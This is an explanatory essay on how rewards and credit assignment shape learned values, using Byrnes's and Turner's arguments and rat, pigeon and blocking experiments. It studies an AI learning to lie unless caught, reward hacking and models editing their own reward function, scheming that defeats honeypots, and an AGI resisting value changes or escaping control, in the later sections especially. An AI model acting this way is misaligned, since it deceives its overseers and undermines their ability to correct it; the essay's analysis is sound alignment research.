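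Byrnes's agent can think far ahead, but it is at the short end of this scale because its reward function doesn't score that far ahead. If the agent imagines a cake it will eat next week, the reward function responds to the scorecard for that one thought and to the present state of the body. It doesn't add up rewards over the imagined week.

### Reward as a trainer

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner published an essay arguing that reward is not the optimization target. He meant that reward changes an agent's habits of thought and action, but the agent need not pursue reward itself. When someone bites into a pizza, the taste sets off a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is close by. Unless those thoughts were about reward, there is no particular reason to expect this learning to make the person care about reward.

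Turner's main example is a robot that gets a reward whenever a person sees it put away some rubbish and presses a button. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand what the button does. Turner doubts that it would then grab the button. Its training strengthened thoughts about rubbish, and it can foresee that pressing the button repeatedly would make it care about pressing buttons and leave the rubbish where it is, so the plan is bad by its present standards.

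Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally hard for anything that always goes along with reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things equally, because all three get the same rewards. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but the animals it produced mostly want other things.

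Turner also points out that the theorems showing that certain learning methods reach the best possible policy for their reward function assume the agent tries everything. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. If people did try everything, he says, their learning algorithm would make them drug addicts, because the high value of a drug on the other side of the world would gradually spread back to wherever they are now.

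This is an argument about what we should expect, and Turner notes its limits. He wrote it about "model-free" methods, in which the agent learns what to do without planning in a world model. He expects much the same of many agents that do plan, but not all of them. An idealized agent that searched through every future for the most reward would want reward. He suspects the difference depends on how much of an agent's computation goes into searching while it acts. H plays a similar role in the planning score.

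Some readers thought the slogan was too simple. One wrote that it seems appropriate to call reward the optimization target of an agent that plans by optimizing a reward function. Part of the disagreement is over what "optimize" refers to. *Two notions of a goal* separates the optimizing that happens when an agent learns from the optimizing it does when it acts. If training stops before the agent is deployed, only the second continues. People keep learning as they act, so both happen at once, and the same would be true of a brain-like AGI. Its reward function would keep changing its goals, even if reward itself was never one of them.

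### Agents that do come to want reward

Under this argument, reward can still become one of the things an agent values. Byrnes thinks an agent would come to want reward in the same way it comes to want cake, once it has the concept and credit assignment has given that concept a positive value. He believes that nearly everyone wants to feel good to some extent, and that hardly anyone wants only that. Turner similarly thinks most people would choose the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This is awkward for his view, because he defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably makes that sort of choice, though he thinks pleasure motivates people only weakly.

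A commenter on Turner's essay proposed a test. An agent does a simple task near its starting point, while far away a machine sets a pattern of buttons that determines the reward. The pattern matches how well the agent did the task in 99% of cases and is random in the rest. The commenter expected an ordinary agent to learn the task and never touch the buttons, as long as random fiddling had a downside. He expected a sizeable share of agents that plan with a learned model to go for the buttons, and an agent built to explore hard problems to do so more often still. Turner said these sounded roughly like his own predictions, though he doubted that the exploring agent would be after reward. These are untested forecasts, but they suggest that how an agent explores matters as much as what it gets rewards for.

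Turner now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise by itself. He had assumed that an agent would form most of its values before it learned what reward was. But language models have already learned the word when reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning.

As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model by small steps into altering its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That fits his view, but a model might leave its reward function alone for many reasons, and the model tested was from an earlier generation.

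Other commenters think the behaviour of language models has already refuted Turner's claim, because the models often cheat on their tasks. Turner answers that most of this cheating is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. The model has found an unintended way to look successful, but this doesn't show whether it wants the reward, the appearance of success or something else. He admits that nobody has a reliable way to find out, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. The same problem makes his own claim hard to test.

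### Are preferences in the critic or in the actor?

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's dopamine system, goes further than Byrnes in one respect. He proposes that human preferences are largely the output of a critic, which would make a person's "values" almost the same thing as values in reinforcement learning. In his account, when someone says she values freedom, her concept of freedom triggers dopamine release, just as a light that predicts food does in a monkey. If so, engineers might be able to read and edit an AI's values in one place.

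The evidence is indirect, as Herd says. Dopamine neurons in monkeys respond when the animals are about to learn how much water they will get, even if learning it cannot change the amount. Brain scans of people receiving money or social approval show activity consistent with dopamine release. Neither finding involves anything as abstract as freedom.

One commenter objected that it would be wrong to say he prefers heroin, even though it would greatly excite the critic in his brain. He wrote that his avoidance of heroin comes from his life history and is stored in the actor, the part that chooses actions. In his view, his reward circuitry, separated from the rest of his brain, would not show what he values.

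Part of this disagreement is about terminology. The commenter was thinking of the circuits that would react to heroin itself, which this report counts as part of the reward function. Herd meant the learned predictor, which may never have learned to predict anything good from heroin. He replied that the two of them largely agreed. He thinks that both the actor and the critic store what a person has learned from experience, and that when the person imagines the results of a choice before acting, the critic judges how good those results are.

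In machines, an actor can choose a plan that its critic rates poorly. Turner points out that this happened in the work that first documented goal misgeneralization in trained agents. Many actor-critic programs use the critic only to train the actor, which then chooses actions without it. After training, the critic's values no longer affect what the agent does, so using them to infer what the agent wants could be badly misleading.

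One answer to Turner was that the label on a component doesn't matter. An object conserves momentum even if someone has labelled it with the wrong number, and an agent can likewise act consistently with some value function even if the part called "critic" holds a different one. That is true, but we can describe almost any behaviour after the fact as the pursuit of some value, so a value function inferred only from behaviour predicts little about what the agent will do next.

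This problem affects Byrnes's design less, because its value function keeps scoring thoughts while the agent acts. But the value function can only score thoughts that come up, so whatever determines which thoughts come up also influences the plan. For other actor-critic agents, it would be safer to say that learned parts choose the plan than to say that the learned value function does.

### The rats that suddenly wanted salt

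If learned values choose an animal's plans, an animal that has learned that something is bad should avoid it until new experience teaches it otherwise. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment in which rats approached something they had learned was bad, before any new experience had taught them otherwise.

Twelve rats were trained in a chamber where a lever sometimes came out of the wall together with a sound. Each time, a tube then squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was 9% salt, about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and a third lever was followed by neither. Pressing the levers did not change what the rats received. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled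 the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt deficiency. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so this state was new to them. The next day the levers came out again, but nothing followed them. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They engaged with it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the control lever did not change.

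The rats were drawn to the lever before they had tasted salt in their new state, so they'd had no chance to learn that it would now taste good. When they did get the salt water later that day, they mostly licked their lips, but the lever became no more attractive than it already was. Five days later, with their salt levels back to normal, the rats had lost much of their interest in the lever, though this result is a little harder to interpret because they'd had free access to weaker salt water in the meantime.

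The ordinary TD rule cannot produce the rats' immediate desire for the salt lever. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and training has given the lever a value of −1. The value rises to −0.5 the first time the lever comes out and no salt follows, and to −0.25 the next time. It would take many trials to get close to 0 and could never rise above it.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, gave rats salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. When the rats were later tested with nothing to drink in either, salt-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats the water compartment. Swapping the rats' states reversed their preferences. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, mention studies in which salt-deprived rats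 sought out a bitter or sour taste that had previously been mixed with salt, though they had never tasted salt while deprived.

Zhang and colleagues have a formula for such effects. With some simplification, the pull of a cue is

(r + log κ) + γV(s′)

where r is what the animal has learned about the cue's outcome and κ (kappa) depends on the present state of the brain. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value stands. If r is −1 and log κ rises to 2, the pull becomes +1 with no new learning (taking V(s′) to be 0). This describes the change without quite explaining it. The sugar lever and the control lever didn't change, so κ must apply to salt in particular, and the brain must know which lever means salt.

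Dayan and Berridge therefore argue that the rats used a kind of model. The rats had learned that the lever was bad and also which taste it signaled, and their brains worked out what that taste was worth in their new state. This is still puzzling, because the rats had only unpleasant memories of strong salt. Dayan and Berridge say the search tree would have to grow a new leaf.

Byrnes thinks that the missing information was innate. Salt deficiency can kill, so he expects the genome to include a rule that salt is good when the body is short of it. In his 2024 essay, the Thought Assessors predicted that salt was about to arrive both before and after the injection, and only the Steering Subsystem's response changed. If p is the learned prediction of salt and w is the weight that innate circuitry gives it, the lever's value is w × p. Training brings p to 1 while w is −1, so the lever's value is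 −1. The injection changes w to +1, which raises the lever's value to +1 with no change in p. The 2024 essay replaces *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which Byrnes has marked as containing many mistakes.

If this is right, the four-step argument needs a correction. The rats still chose before any reward arrived, and their choice still depended on a learned prediction. But the lever's only learned value was negative, and the rats went to it anyway. The reward function had not only trained the chooser in the past but also set the value of a learned expectation at the moment of choice.

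When programmers change the reward function of a simple game-playing agent, its behaviour changes slowly, as it learns. In an agent that worked like the rats, changing the innate weights would change its desires at once, at least for things it had a separate prediction for. Byrnes compares this to a steering wheel, but agrees with a reader that an AGI with goals of its own would want to stop people from turning the wheel.

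Byrnes raises a rival explanation that would leave the original claim intact. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt now and then, and their feed must have tasted slightly salty. Their value function may have learned that salt is good when the body lacks it, and extended this to a much stronger taste. He thinks this is less likely because of other experiments, but it isn't far-fetched. Something similar seems to have happened in a thirst experiment, where rats behaved as if they already knew that very dilute sugar water would quench their thirst, presumably because it tasted like the ordinary water they had always drunk.

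### When innate knowledge doesn't reach the choice

That thirst experiment was a variation on earlier work by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which rats failed to do what the salt rats did. Hungry rats learned that pressing a lever gave them sugar water and pulling a chain gave them food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and the chain. A thirsty rat ought to prefer the lever, but these rats used the two equally. Only rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty, and so had learned that it was worth more to them in that state, pressed the lever more.

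Byrnes thinks the difference is mainly due to timing. The salt lever stayed out for 8 seconds and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press the lever, walk to a drinking place and open a flap. He thinks rodents rely on valence alone for anything more than a few seconds away. If so, the Steering Subsystem would have no sign that a drink was coming while the rat was considering the lever, and could not use its information about thirst.

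The best support for this comes from an accidental observation. Rats that had learned to press a food lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. Pressing the lever was several steps from eating and kept its learned value, while the rats' lack of hunger immediately affected whether they opened the flap, which was right next to the food. The smell of the food behind the flap could also explain the difference, but Byrnes reports that a more careful study in 1995 confirmed that the need to learn from experience grows with distance from the outcome.

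Long repetition strengthens the effect. A 1982 study found that rats which had practised an action many times kept doing it after its outcome had lost its value. Byrnes's explanation is that the value had moved from the outcome to the action, so the rats no longer had to think of the food to want to press the lever. The stored value determined what these rats did, and the food and their current need for it had little influence.

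Byrnes reads a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas as a case where an innate need gave rats energy but no plan. Salt-deprived rats pressed a lever more even though the salt water was some steps away, which could look like a counterexample to the claim that learned values choose the plan. But they pressed it just as much if the lever had earlier given them plain water and the salt water had come by itself. Byrnes thinks that merely being in the cage made them expect salt, which made whatever they thought of doing seem like a good idea, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do.

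The claim that learned values choose the plan holds up better for distant outcomes than for near ones. Byrnes worries about plans with distant outcomes, in which an AGI would work towards something for weeks or years.

Byrnes's one human example is a story Dickinson told about himself. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he tasted it. Byrnes supposes that after this Dickinson would not have set out for watermelon again, because the bad experience had changed the learned value. In January 2026 Byrnes added that this was too simple, since after the gagging even the idea of watermelon would probably have turned Dickinson's stomach. In people, at least, the brain seems to predict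 some bodily reactions further ahead than his account allowed.

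## How credit goes to the wrong concept

Dickinson was sick after drinking too much wine, but the next morning watermelon made him gag. Credit assignment had apparently linked his sickness to the watermelon from that evening instead of the wine. Byrnes thinks the same kind of process would determine what a brain-like AGI wants, and he describes the human version as "some dumb algorithm in the brain".

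### Wanting something takes a concept of it

On Byrnes's account, values can attach only to learned concepts in the world model, so people cannot like or dislike a pattern they have never conceived of. They might enjoy it if they came across it, but they can't want it or plan to get it beforehand.

One reader of the series objected that someone who enjoys the affection of two species of cat will probably enjoy that of a third, so she must have liked the third species before she met it. Byrnes answered that she neither liked nor disliked it, though she would have liked it if she had thought of it. He compared the question to asking a woman whether she already found her boyfriend cute a year before she first saw him. The reader conceded the point. The disagreement is partly about how people use the word "like", but under either usage, people don't seek out an animal they have never thought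 of.

In an AGI, value would likewise attach to whichever of its concepts were available when a reward arrived, and these might not match the programmers' concepts. People have concepts such as "ghost" that correspond to nothing real, and Byrnes expects a machine's concepts to relate to ours in complicated ways.

How much someone values an outcome also depends on which concepts they use to think about it. Byrnes imagines a prize-winner who can have five lovely plates (A), the same five plus ten ugly ones (B), or five plates that are just OK (C). She might take B over A because it is more stuff, C over B because the set looks better on the whole, and A over C for the same reason, so her preferences are circular. Byrnes says nobody has run this exact experiment, and one reader couldn't see why anyone would pick C over B. Byrnes expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences too,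 though he thinks they would fix the ones they noticed, as smart people do.

### Whatever thought is active gets the credit

Byrnes offers this rule as a first approximation: "whatever thought is active right now gets the credit". When a Thought Assessor's prediction turns out wrong, the learning algorithm adjusts the connections from whichever inputs were active, regardless of what caused the reward. Someone who wins a prize may come to feel better about hard work or about the lucky underwear she was wearing, depending on which she was thinking about.

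Which concept gets the credit depends on exactly when credit assignment runs. Suppose a man is walking down the street thinking about last night's television when somebody punches him in the back. If credit assignment ran at that instant, he would brace for back pain every time he thought of the programme. Byrnes believes that the brain mostly avoids this by shifting attention to the punch first and updating the assessors just afterwards. These steps are only fractions of a second apart, and Byrnes allows that the man might still come to dread the programme a little.

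The rule also needs to allow for what Byrnes calls prior expectations, which are limits on which concepts can get which kind of credit. For example, an assessor whose inputs all came from the visual cortex could credit only visual concepts. Such a limit can speed up learning by leaving fewer candidates to sort through.

The classic evidence is an experiment that John Garcia and Robert Koelling published in 1966. Thirsty rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a click. The experimenters then gave some rats an electric shock and made others ill with X-rays or a toxin. Later the rats could drink either flavoured water without the light and click, or plain water with them. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour, and the shocked rats avoided the light and click. Neither group avoided the other signal much.

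All the rats had tasted, seen and heard the same things before the harm, so a rule that credits every active concept equally can't explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that something in the rat limits in advance which kinds of cue can be linked to which kinds of harm. Byrnes tentatively suggests that the assessor for nausea might get its inputs from the taste area of the cortex, and the assessor for freezing from areas that handle sights and sounds.

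Nausea also works on a different timescale. Food poisoning takes hours to make an animal sick, and the animal then comes to dislike what it tasted a few hours before. Byrnes cites a 2015 paper by Adaikkan and Rosenblum on neurons in the taste area, which enter a particular chemical state after they fire and stay in it for several hours. On his reading, nausea assigns credit to the neurons in this state, even if they are no longer active. Engineers call such a marker an eligibility trace.

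This design makes sense for an animal that might eat something poisonous, but it fails when something other than food caused the nausea. Another reader wrote that his brother liked mushrooms until the family ate some at a restaurant and then drove home over winding mountain roads. The boy got carsick and hated mushrooms from then on. If the assessor for nausea takes only tastes as inputs, it could not have linked the nausea to the road.

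### Dividing the credit between two concepts

Several concepts are usually active at once, so the credit has to be divided. The simplest model treats the predicted reward as a sum. Give each concept i a weight wᵢ, and let xᵢ be 1 when the concept is active and 0 when it isn't. The prediction and the update are then

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

wᵢ becomes wᵢ + αᵢxᵢ(r − V)

where r is the reward and αᵢ is a learning rate for that concept. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which two psychologists proposed in the 1970s to explain animal conditioning. (The version in *How common is a common error term?* (2022) also has a rate for the outcome, which can be set to 1 here.) According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024), their critical change to an earlier formula was to calculate the error once, from everything present, instead of separately for each cue. The concepts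 therefore compete. Whatever one of them already predicts is no longer available to the others.

The rule ignores time within a trial but is otherwise the temporal-difference rule for a case in which nothing follows the reward. Gershman (2015) notes in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* that it is a form of the least-mean-squares rule, a standard way for engineers to fit a weighted sum by reducing its squared error a little at a time. Byrnes supposes that the assessors do something functionally similar. A real value function would be far more complicated than a sum, so the example below shows only how credit can divide.

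Suppose an AI writes reports and gets a reward of 1 whenever the concepts "the operator is pleased" and "the report is accurate" are active together. Each concept's weight starts at 0. The learning rate is 0.3 for the first concept and 0.1 for the second.

| Report | Error | Weight of "the operator is pleased" | Weight of "the report is accurate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
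| 3 | 0.36 | 0.588 | 0.196 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.745 | 0.248 |

Each report removes 40% of the remaining error, so the errors add up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5. Each weight ends up at its learning rate times that total, which is 0.75 for the operator's pleasure and 0.25 for accuracy.

The rates might differ because some things are easier to notice, as a smile is easier to notice than accuracy, which takes checking. The Rescorla-Wagner model multiplies each update by terms for how salient the cue and the outcome are. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) explains that the model uses this to account for stronger learning about more salient cues.

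If the designers wanted accurate reports, this agent has learned the wrong thing, although all its predictions are now right. It expects a reward of 1 and gets 1. The designers would have preferred weights of 0 and 1, but those would predict the same rewards, as would any other pair that adds up to 1. The predictions would differ only for a plan that offered one concept without the other.

The final weights also depend on the starting weights. If earlier experience had already given the operator's pleasure a weight of 0.8, only 0.2 would remain to be divided, and the weights would settle at 0.95 for pleasure and 0.05 for accuracy. If pleasure had started at 1, accuracy would get no weight. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers". The agent keeps the first concept that predicts the reward well, even if others would have predicted it equally well.

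If both weights start at 1, the split in the table reverses. They could start there if the agent had first met each concept without the other and got a reward of 1 each time. When the two occur together, the agent expects 2 and gets 1, so both weights fall. The weight on the operator's pleasure falls further because it has the higher learning rate, settling at 0.25 while the other settles at 0.75. Gershman describes an experiment by Robert Rescorla that found a similar drop in animals. After two cues had each come with the same outcome, presenting both together with that outcome weakened the response to each.

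### What blocking shows

The best-known evidence that earlier learning keeps later concepts from getting credit is an experiment by the psychologist Leon Kamin. *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) describes it in detail. Rats learned to press a bar for food. One group then got eight trials in which a noise and a light came on together, followed by a foot shock. Another group got the same eight trials, but only after sixteen in which the noise alone came before the shock.

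Kamin then turned on the light alone and measured how much the rats slowed their pressing. The suppression ratio is 0 if a rat stops pressing altogether and 0.5 if it presses as usual. It was about 0.05 in the group that had only met the noise and light together, so those rats had learned to fear the light. It was 0.45 in the group that had already learned about the noise, so those rats hardly reacted. Both groups had experienced the light and shock together equally often. The second group already expected the shock because of the noise, so there was almost no prediction error to drive learning about the light, an effect psychologists call blocking.

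Kamin also tested a weaker cue, replacing the 80-decibel noise with a 50-decibel one and training rats with the noise and the light together from the start. When he later played the faint noise alone, the ratio was again 0.45, although rats could learn to fear that noise when it was the only cue. This effect, called overshadowing, is the closest match in the animal evidence to the 0.75 and 0.25 split, though it was more lopsided.

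Blocking had been central to learning theory for decades when Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments that failed to find it. Seraganian defends Kamin, pointing out that in ten of the experiments both cues were sounds, so rats may have carried their fear over from one to the other. In three more, the comparison group hadn't learned to fear the added cue either, so there was no learning to block. Kamin also used only the first test trial, while Maes and colleagues averaged up to ten, during which the rats were learning that the shock no longer came.

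These are fair complaints, but Maes and colleagues had taken their methods from studies that did find blocking, and leaving out the three experiments with nothing to block did not change their result. One of Seraganian's explanations also fits poorly with the theory he is defending. In the first experiment, rats that had already learned to fear a light came to fear an added tone as much as the comparison group did, and he suggests that the tone was more salient. But under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a fully expected shock produces no prediction error, so the rats should learn nothing about the tone, however salient it is.

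The effect can be small in people. Participants in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (2023) judged which foods caused allergies, and gave blocked foods an average allergy score of 0.55 and comparison foods 0.61. Finders Keepers is probably a real tendency in animals, but we can't rely on it in every case.

Other findings count against the rule more directly. If two cues together precede a reward, and then one of them alone precedes the same reward, rats and people can come to respond less to the other cue. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this effect, because xᵢ is 0 for an absent cue, so its weight doesn't change. Neither can Byrnes's rule, taken literally. Gershman favours a model that also tracks how uncertain each weight is and how the weights depend on each other. If this model has learned that two weights must add up to 1, it lowers one when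 the other turns out to be higher than it had estimated.

That model also explains why animals are slower to learn about a cue they have often met with no consequence. They are already fairly sure that it predicts nothing. Perhaps this is why Dickinson's nausea became associated with the watermelon, if wine was the more familiar taste. If brains work like this, the credit rule is more sophisticated than Byrnes's first approximation, and some misplaced credit would move once the agent met one concept without the other.

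### Where the wrong concept comes from

In the example with the reports, two concepts always occur together. *The technical alignment problem* describes a worse case. In practice, an agent penalized for lying gets the penalty only when somebody catches the lie, so "lying" and "getting caught lying" fit its history equally well. The concept of the reward signal itself also fits any history, because the signal is present whenever there is a reward. Byrnes suspects that timing and prior expectations could reduce the credit this concept gets, but that preventing it from getting any would take special techniques.

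Credit can also go to the wrong concept because the agent is wrong about what happened. In Byrnes's example, a woman named Tessa punches him in the stomach, and he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. He will then be skittish around Jessa and relaxed around Tessa. The learning rule worked correctly, since it assigned blame to the concept that was active. The error is in the world model, so adjusting the learning rates would not fix it.

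Such cases can be confused with ones in which the innate signal itself was odd. Byrnes used to illustrate misplaced credit with a story by the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she had found true love and turned out to be coming down with the flu. He deleted the story in January 2026 and now thinks that her credit assignment worked as expected, but that an innate reaction was triggered for a strange reason.

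Byrnes also gives human superstitions as an example of misplaced credit, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner provided an animal example. In 1948 he put hungry pigeons, one at a time, in a cage where food appeared at regular intervals whatever the bird did. Six of the eight birds developed a ritual. One turned anticlockwise between deliveries, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner thought that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food came, which made it likely to be doing the same thing when the food came again.

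This is what Byrnes's rule would predict for an animal that knows nothing about the cause, but a 1971 experiment undermined that interpretation. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the procedure and recorded the birds' behavior second by second. Soon after each delivery the birds did various things, but as the next one approached nearly all of them pecked. Accident can't easily explain why nearly all of them settled on the same act. When the early deliveries arrived, the birds had also mostly been holding their heads in the food opening, not pecking. Pigeons eat by pecking, so the birds had probably learned correctly when food was due, and expecting it set off an innate response. Skinner's pigeons are therefore weak evidence for accidental credit, although they remain the standard illustration of it.

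Sometimes there is no suitable concept to take the credit, as is bound to happen early in training, when the world model is almost empty. In the example with the reports, an agent that had not yet formed a concept of accuracy would put the whole weight of 1 on the operator's pleasure. If it formed the concept later, blocking would leave that concept with no weight. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026) describes an imaginary squirrel with the same problem. It learns to find fallen fruit by the shape of a tree during a season when the tree has no smell. When the smell arrives, the squirrel ignores it, even though it is the more noticeable cue, and later cannot use it to find fruit when the tree's shape is out of sight.

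The agent can also influence which concepts get credit through what it thinks about. Byrnes thinks people can't control credit assignment directly, just as they can't decide to cry, but the rule credits active thoughts, and people have some control over those. He guesses that someone who hates a thing could, with effort, come to like it by thinking the right thoughts at the right moment. Suppose the report-writing AI gets a penalty for a careless error while it is dwelling on how unreasonable the deadline was. The weight on "unreasonable deadline" falls, and the weight on "careless work" doesn't change.

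An agent can misdirect credit without intending to. The Thought Generator produces thoughts that score well, and a thought can score well because the Thought Assessors scored it wrongly, so Byrnes sees the two as working against each other. He thinks this is the source of motivated reasoning. His evidence is mostly introspection, and the strength of the effect in a machine is unknown. An AGI might be able to influence its own values more easily than any person can, because it might be able to edit them directly, and one that wanted to protect its present values would have a motive to do so.

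### One signal for every part of the brain

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes considers a different mistake, in which credit goes to parts of the brain that should not get any. He imagines redesigning a man called Ned so that whenever something very bad happens, a learning algorithm adjusts connections throughout his brain to make that event less likely in similar situations. While camping in the Australian outback, Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him.

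The algorithm makes camping in the outback less appealing, as intended. It also makes Ned less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes reduce the chance of another bad signal, but the last two would calm Ned without protecting him from spider bites.

Byrnes argues that brains need separate training signals for choosing plans and for working out what is there. The part that chooses plans should learn from whether things went well, but the part that works out what is there has to learn from whether it was right, or it will drift into wishful thinking. On his account, this is why low-level perception learns purely by prediction and the assessors get their own corrections. It is also why the Steering Subsystem hardly learns at all. If it trained itself to maximise a signal that it also calculated,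 it would probably learn to produce a high signal whatever happened.

Planning and acting may need different signals too. A young songbird has to learn to sing well, which suggests a higher reward for a better song. But it also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and practice matters most when the song is bad, which suggests a higher reward for a worse one. Rewarding improvement instead would discourage a slow learner who should keep practising. Byrnes reports, citing a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg, that birds send one signal to the brain area that controls the song and another to the area that controls whether the bird practises.

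He would like something similar in an AGI. If one reward for inventing a better solar panel trained both the part that designs panels and the part that chooses what to tell people, the AGI might come to use what it says as another way to get the panel built. He would rather train the part that chooses what to say only for honest and clear communication, though he says he has no specific plan for doing this.

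Separate signals would keep wishful thinking out of perception, but credit could still go to the wrong concept within each part. An assessor for honesty could still divide its credit between "what I said was true" and "they believed me". Separate parts can also conflict. Byrnes knows that a certain kind of narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but his brainstem still makes him turn back. He thinks the parts of an AGI might likewise start to trick or hack each other. For example, the planning part might learn to get around whatever was supposed to report on it.

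## What learned values say about plans never tried

During training, the report-writing AI wrote only accurate reports that pleased the operator. It ended with a weight of 0.75 on "the operator is pleased" and 0.25 on "the report is accurate". It then considers two plans it has never tried. A false report that the operator will like scores 0.75, because "the operator is pleased" is the only active concept with any weight. An accurate report that he won't like scores 0.25. The AI prefers the false report, and it has no experience that counts against this preference.

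### Many value functions fit one history

Any other pair of weights that adds up to 1 would have fit the AI's training equally well, but the scores of the two new plans depend on which pair is used.

| Weight of "pleased" | Weight of "accurate" | Accurate, welcome report | False, pleasing report | Accurate, unwelcome report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
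| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The designers wanted the last row, but the AI's record doesn't show which row they got. The record also fits a value function that gives 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise, without adding up weights. Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a theory when rival theories fit the evidence equally well. The rewards here underdetermine the values in the same way.

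Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem* that many value functions fit any actual history of rewards, and that each extends to unfamiliar cases in its own way. One of them always values the reward signal itself. An agent that values its task and an agent that values the signal behave alike until one of them thinks of a way to get the signal without doing the task.

Language models, which are a different kind of system, provide some evidence on this pair. Researchers at OpenAI used synthetic documents to describe what the grader and other parties preferred, then checked whose preference the model followed early and late in reinforcement learning. The model moved towards the grader's preference as training went on, but training made little difference when the choice was between two parties other than the grader. The model's honesty in tests also depended on what it thought the grader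 rewarded. Following the grader's preference is closer to wanting to please the operator than to wanting the signal itself, but the results show that training made the model more sensitive to whoever scores it.

Turner's difficulty, that different motives can produce the same behaviour, applies here too. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn points out that a model may behave truthfully after training because it is truthful, or because it realizes it has to look truthful during testing.

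### Punished for lying, or for getting caught

Rewards often distinguish between the two items in Byrnes's other pair, "negative reward for lying" and "negative reward for getting caught lying". Let a be the weight on "lying" and b the weight on "getting caught". If the developers have caught every lie and each brought a reward of −1, any a and b that add up to −1 will fit. If some lies went undetected and brought a reward of 0, only a = 0 and b = −1 fit all the rewards. If the undetected lies instead brought a reward of 0.2, the weights that fit are a = 0.2 and b = −1.2, so the agent has learned to like lying and to dislike getting caught. More experience of the same kind would make it more confident in these weights.

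Byrnes makes a similar argument, without the algebra, in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). By "behaviorist" he means a reward function that depends only on the agent's outward behavior and what happens in the world. Such a function will miss some violations, so it rewards "follow the rules" inconsistently and "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently. He expects the agent to end up motivated by whichever idea better predicts the rewards.

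One proposed answer is to give the AI fake opportunities to break the rules, known as honeypots, and penalize it when it takes one. Byrnes thinks this teaches the AI to recognize traps. When he buys a bad scone, he learns that this one was bad, but he still likes good scones. Similarly, a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts still wants to leave, and would do so if a riot opened the gates.

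The prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him, so the analogy assumes that the AI already wants what rule-breaking would bring. Many people who grew up with punishments for stealing won't steal even when nobody is looking, which seems to be what the honeypots were meant to achieve. Byrnes attributes this to human social instincts. He thinks these respond to a person's thoughts as well as their behaviour, and that a machine would lack them by default. If he is wrong about the source of human honesty, his argument about machines is weaker too.

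Another objection is that "don't lie" is a simpler rule than "don't lie unless you can get away with it", and learning algorithms tend to favour simple rules. Byrnes replies that game-playing programs learn values with exceptions, for example that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. In his view, a preference for simplicity would decide between the two rules only if both fit the agent's experience equally well, and once some lies have gone unpunished, the rule with the exception fits better.

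He argues more broadly that escaping control would help an AI get a high score on almost anything, so training for high scores tends to produce AIs that want to escape. He concedes that this is "not airtight", since reinforcement learning often fails to find the most effective strategy. A commenter on the same post thought one of his main arguments supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed", which seems right. The algebra shows which weights fit the rewards best, but an agent that learned early to dislike lying might keep some of that dislike for a long time.

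### Scoring a new thought from old parts

A value function has to return a number for any thought, including thoughts unlike any it has had feedback on. According to Byrnes, it matches parts of the new thought to old thoughts it has had feedback on. If the value is a simple sum, the function adds up the weights of the familiar concepts that are active.

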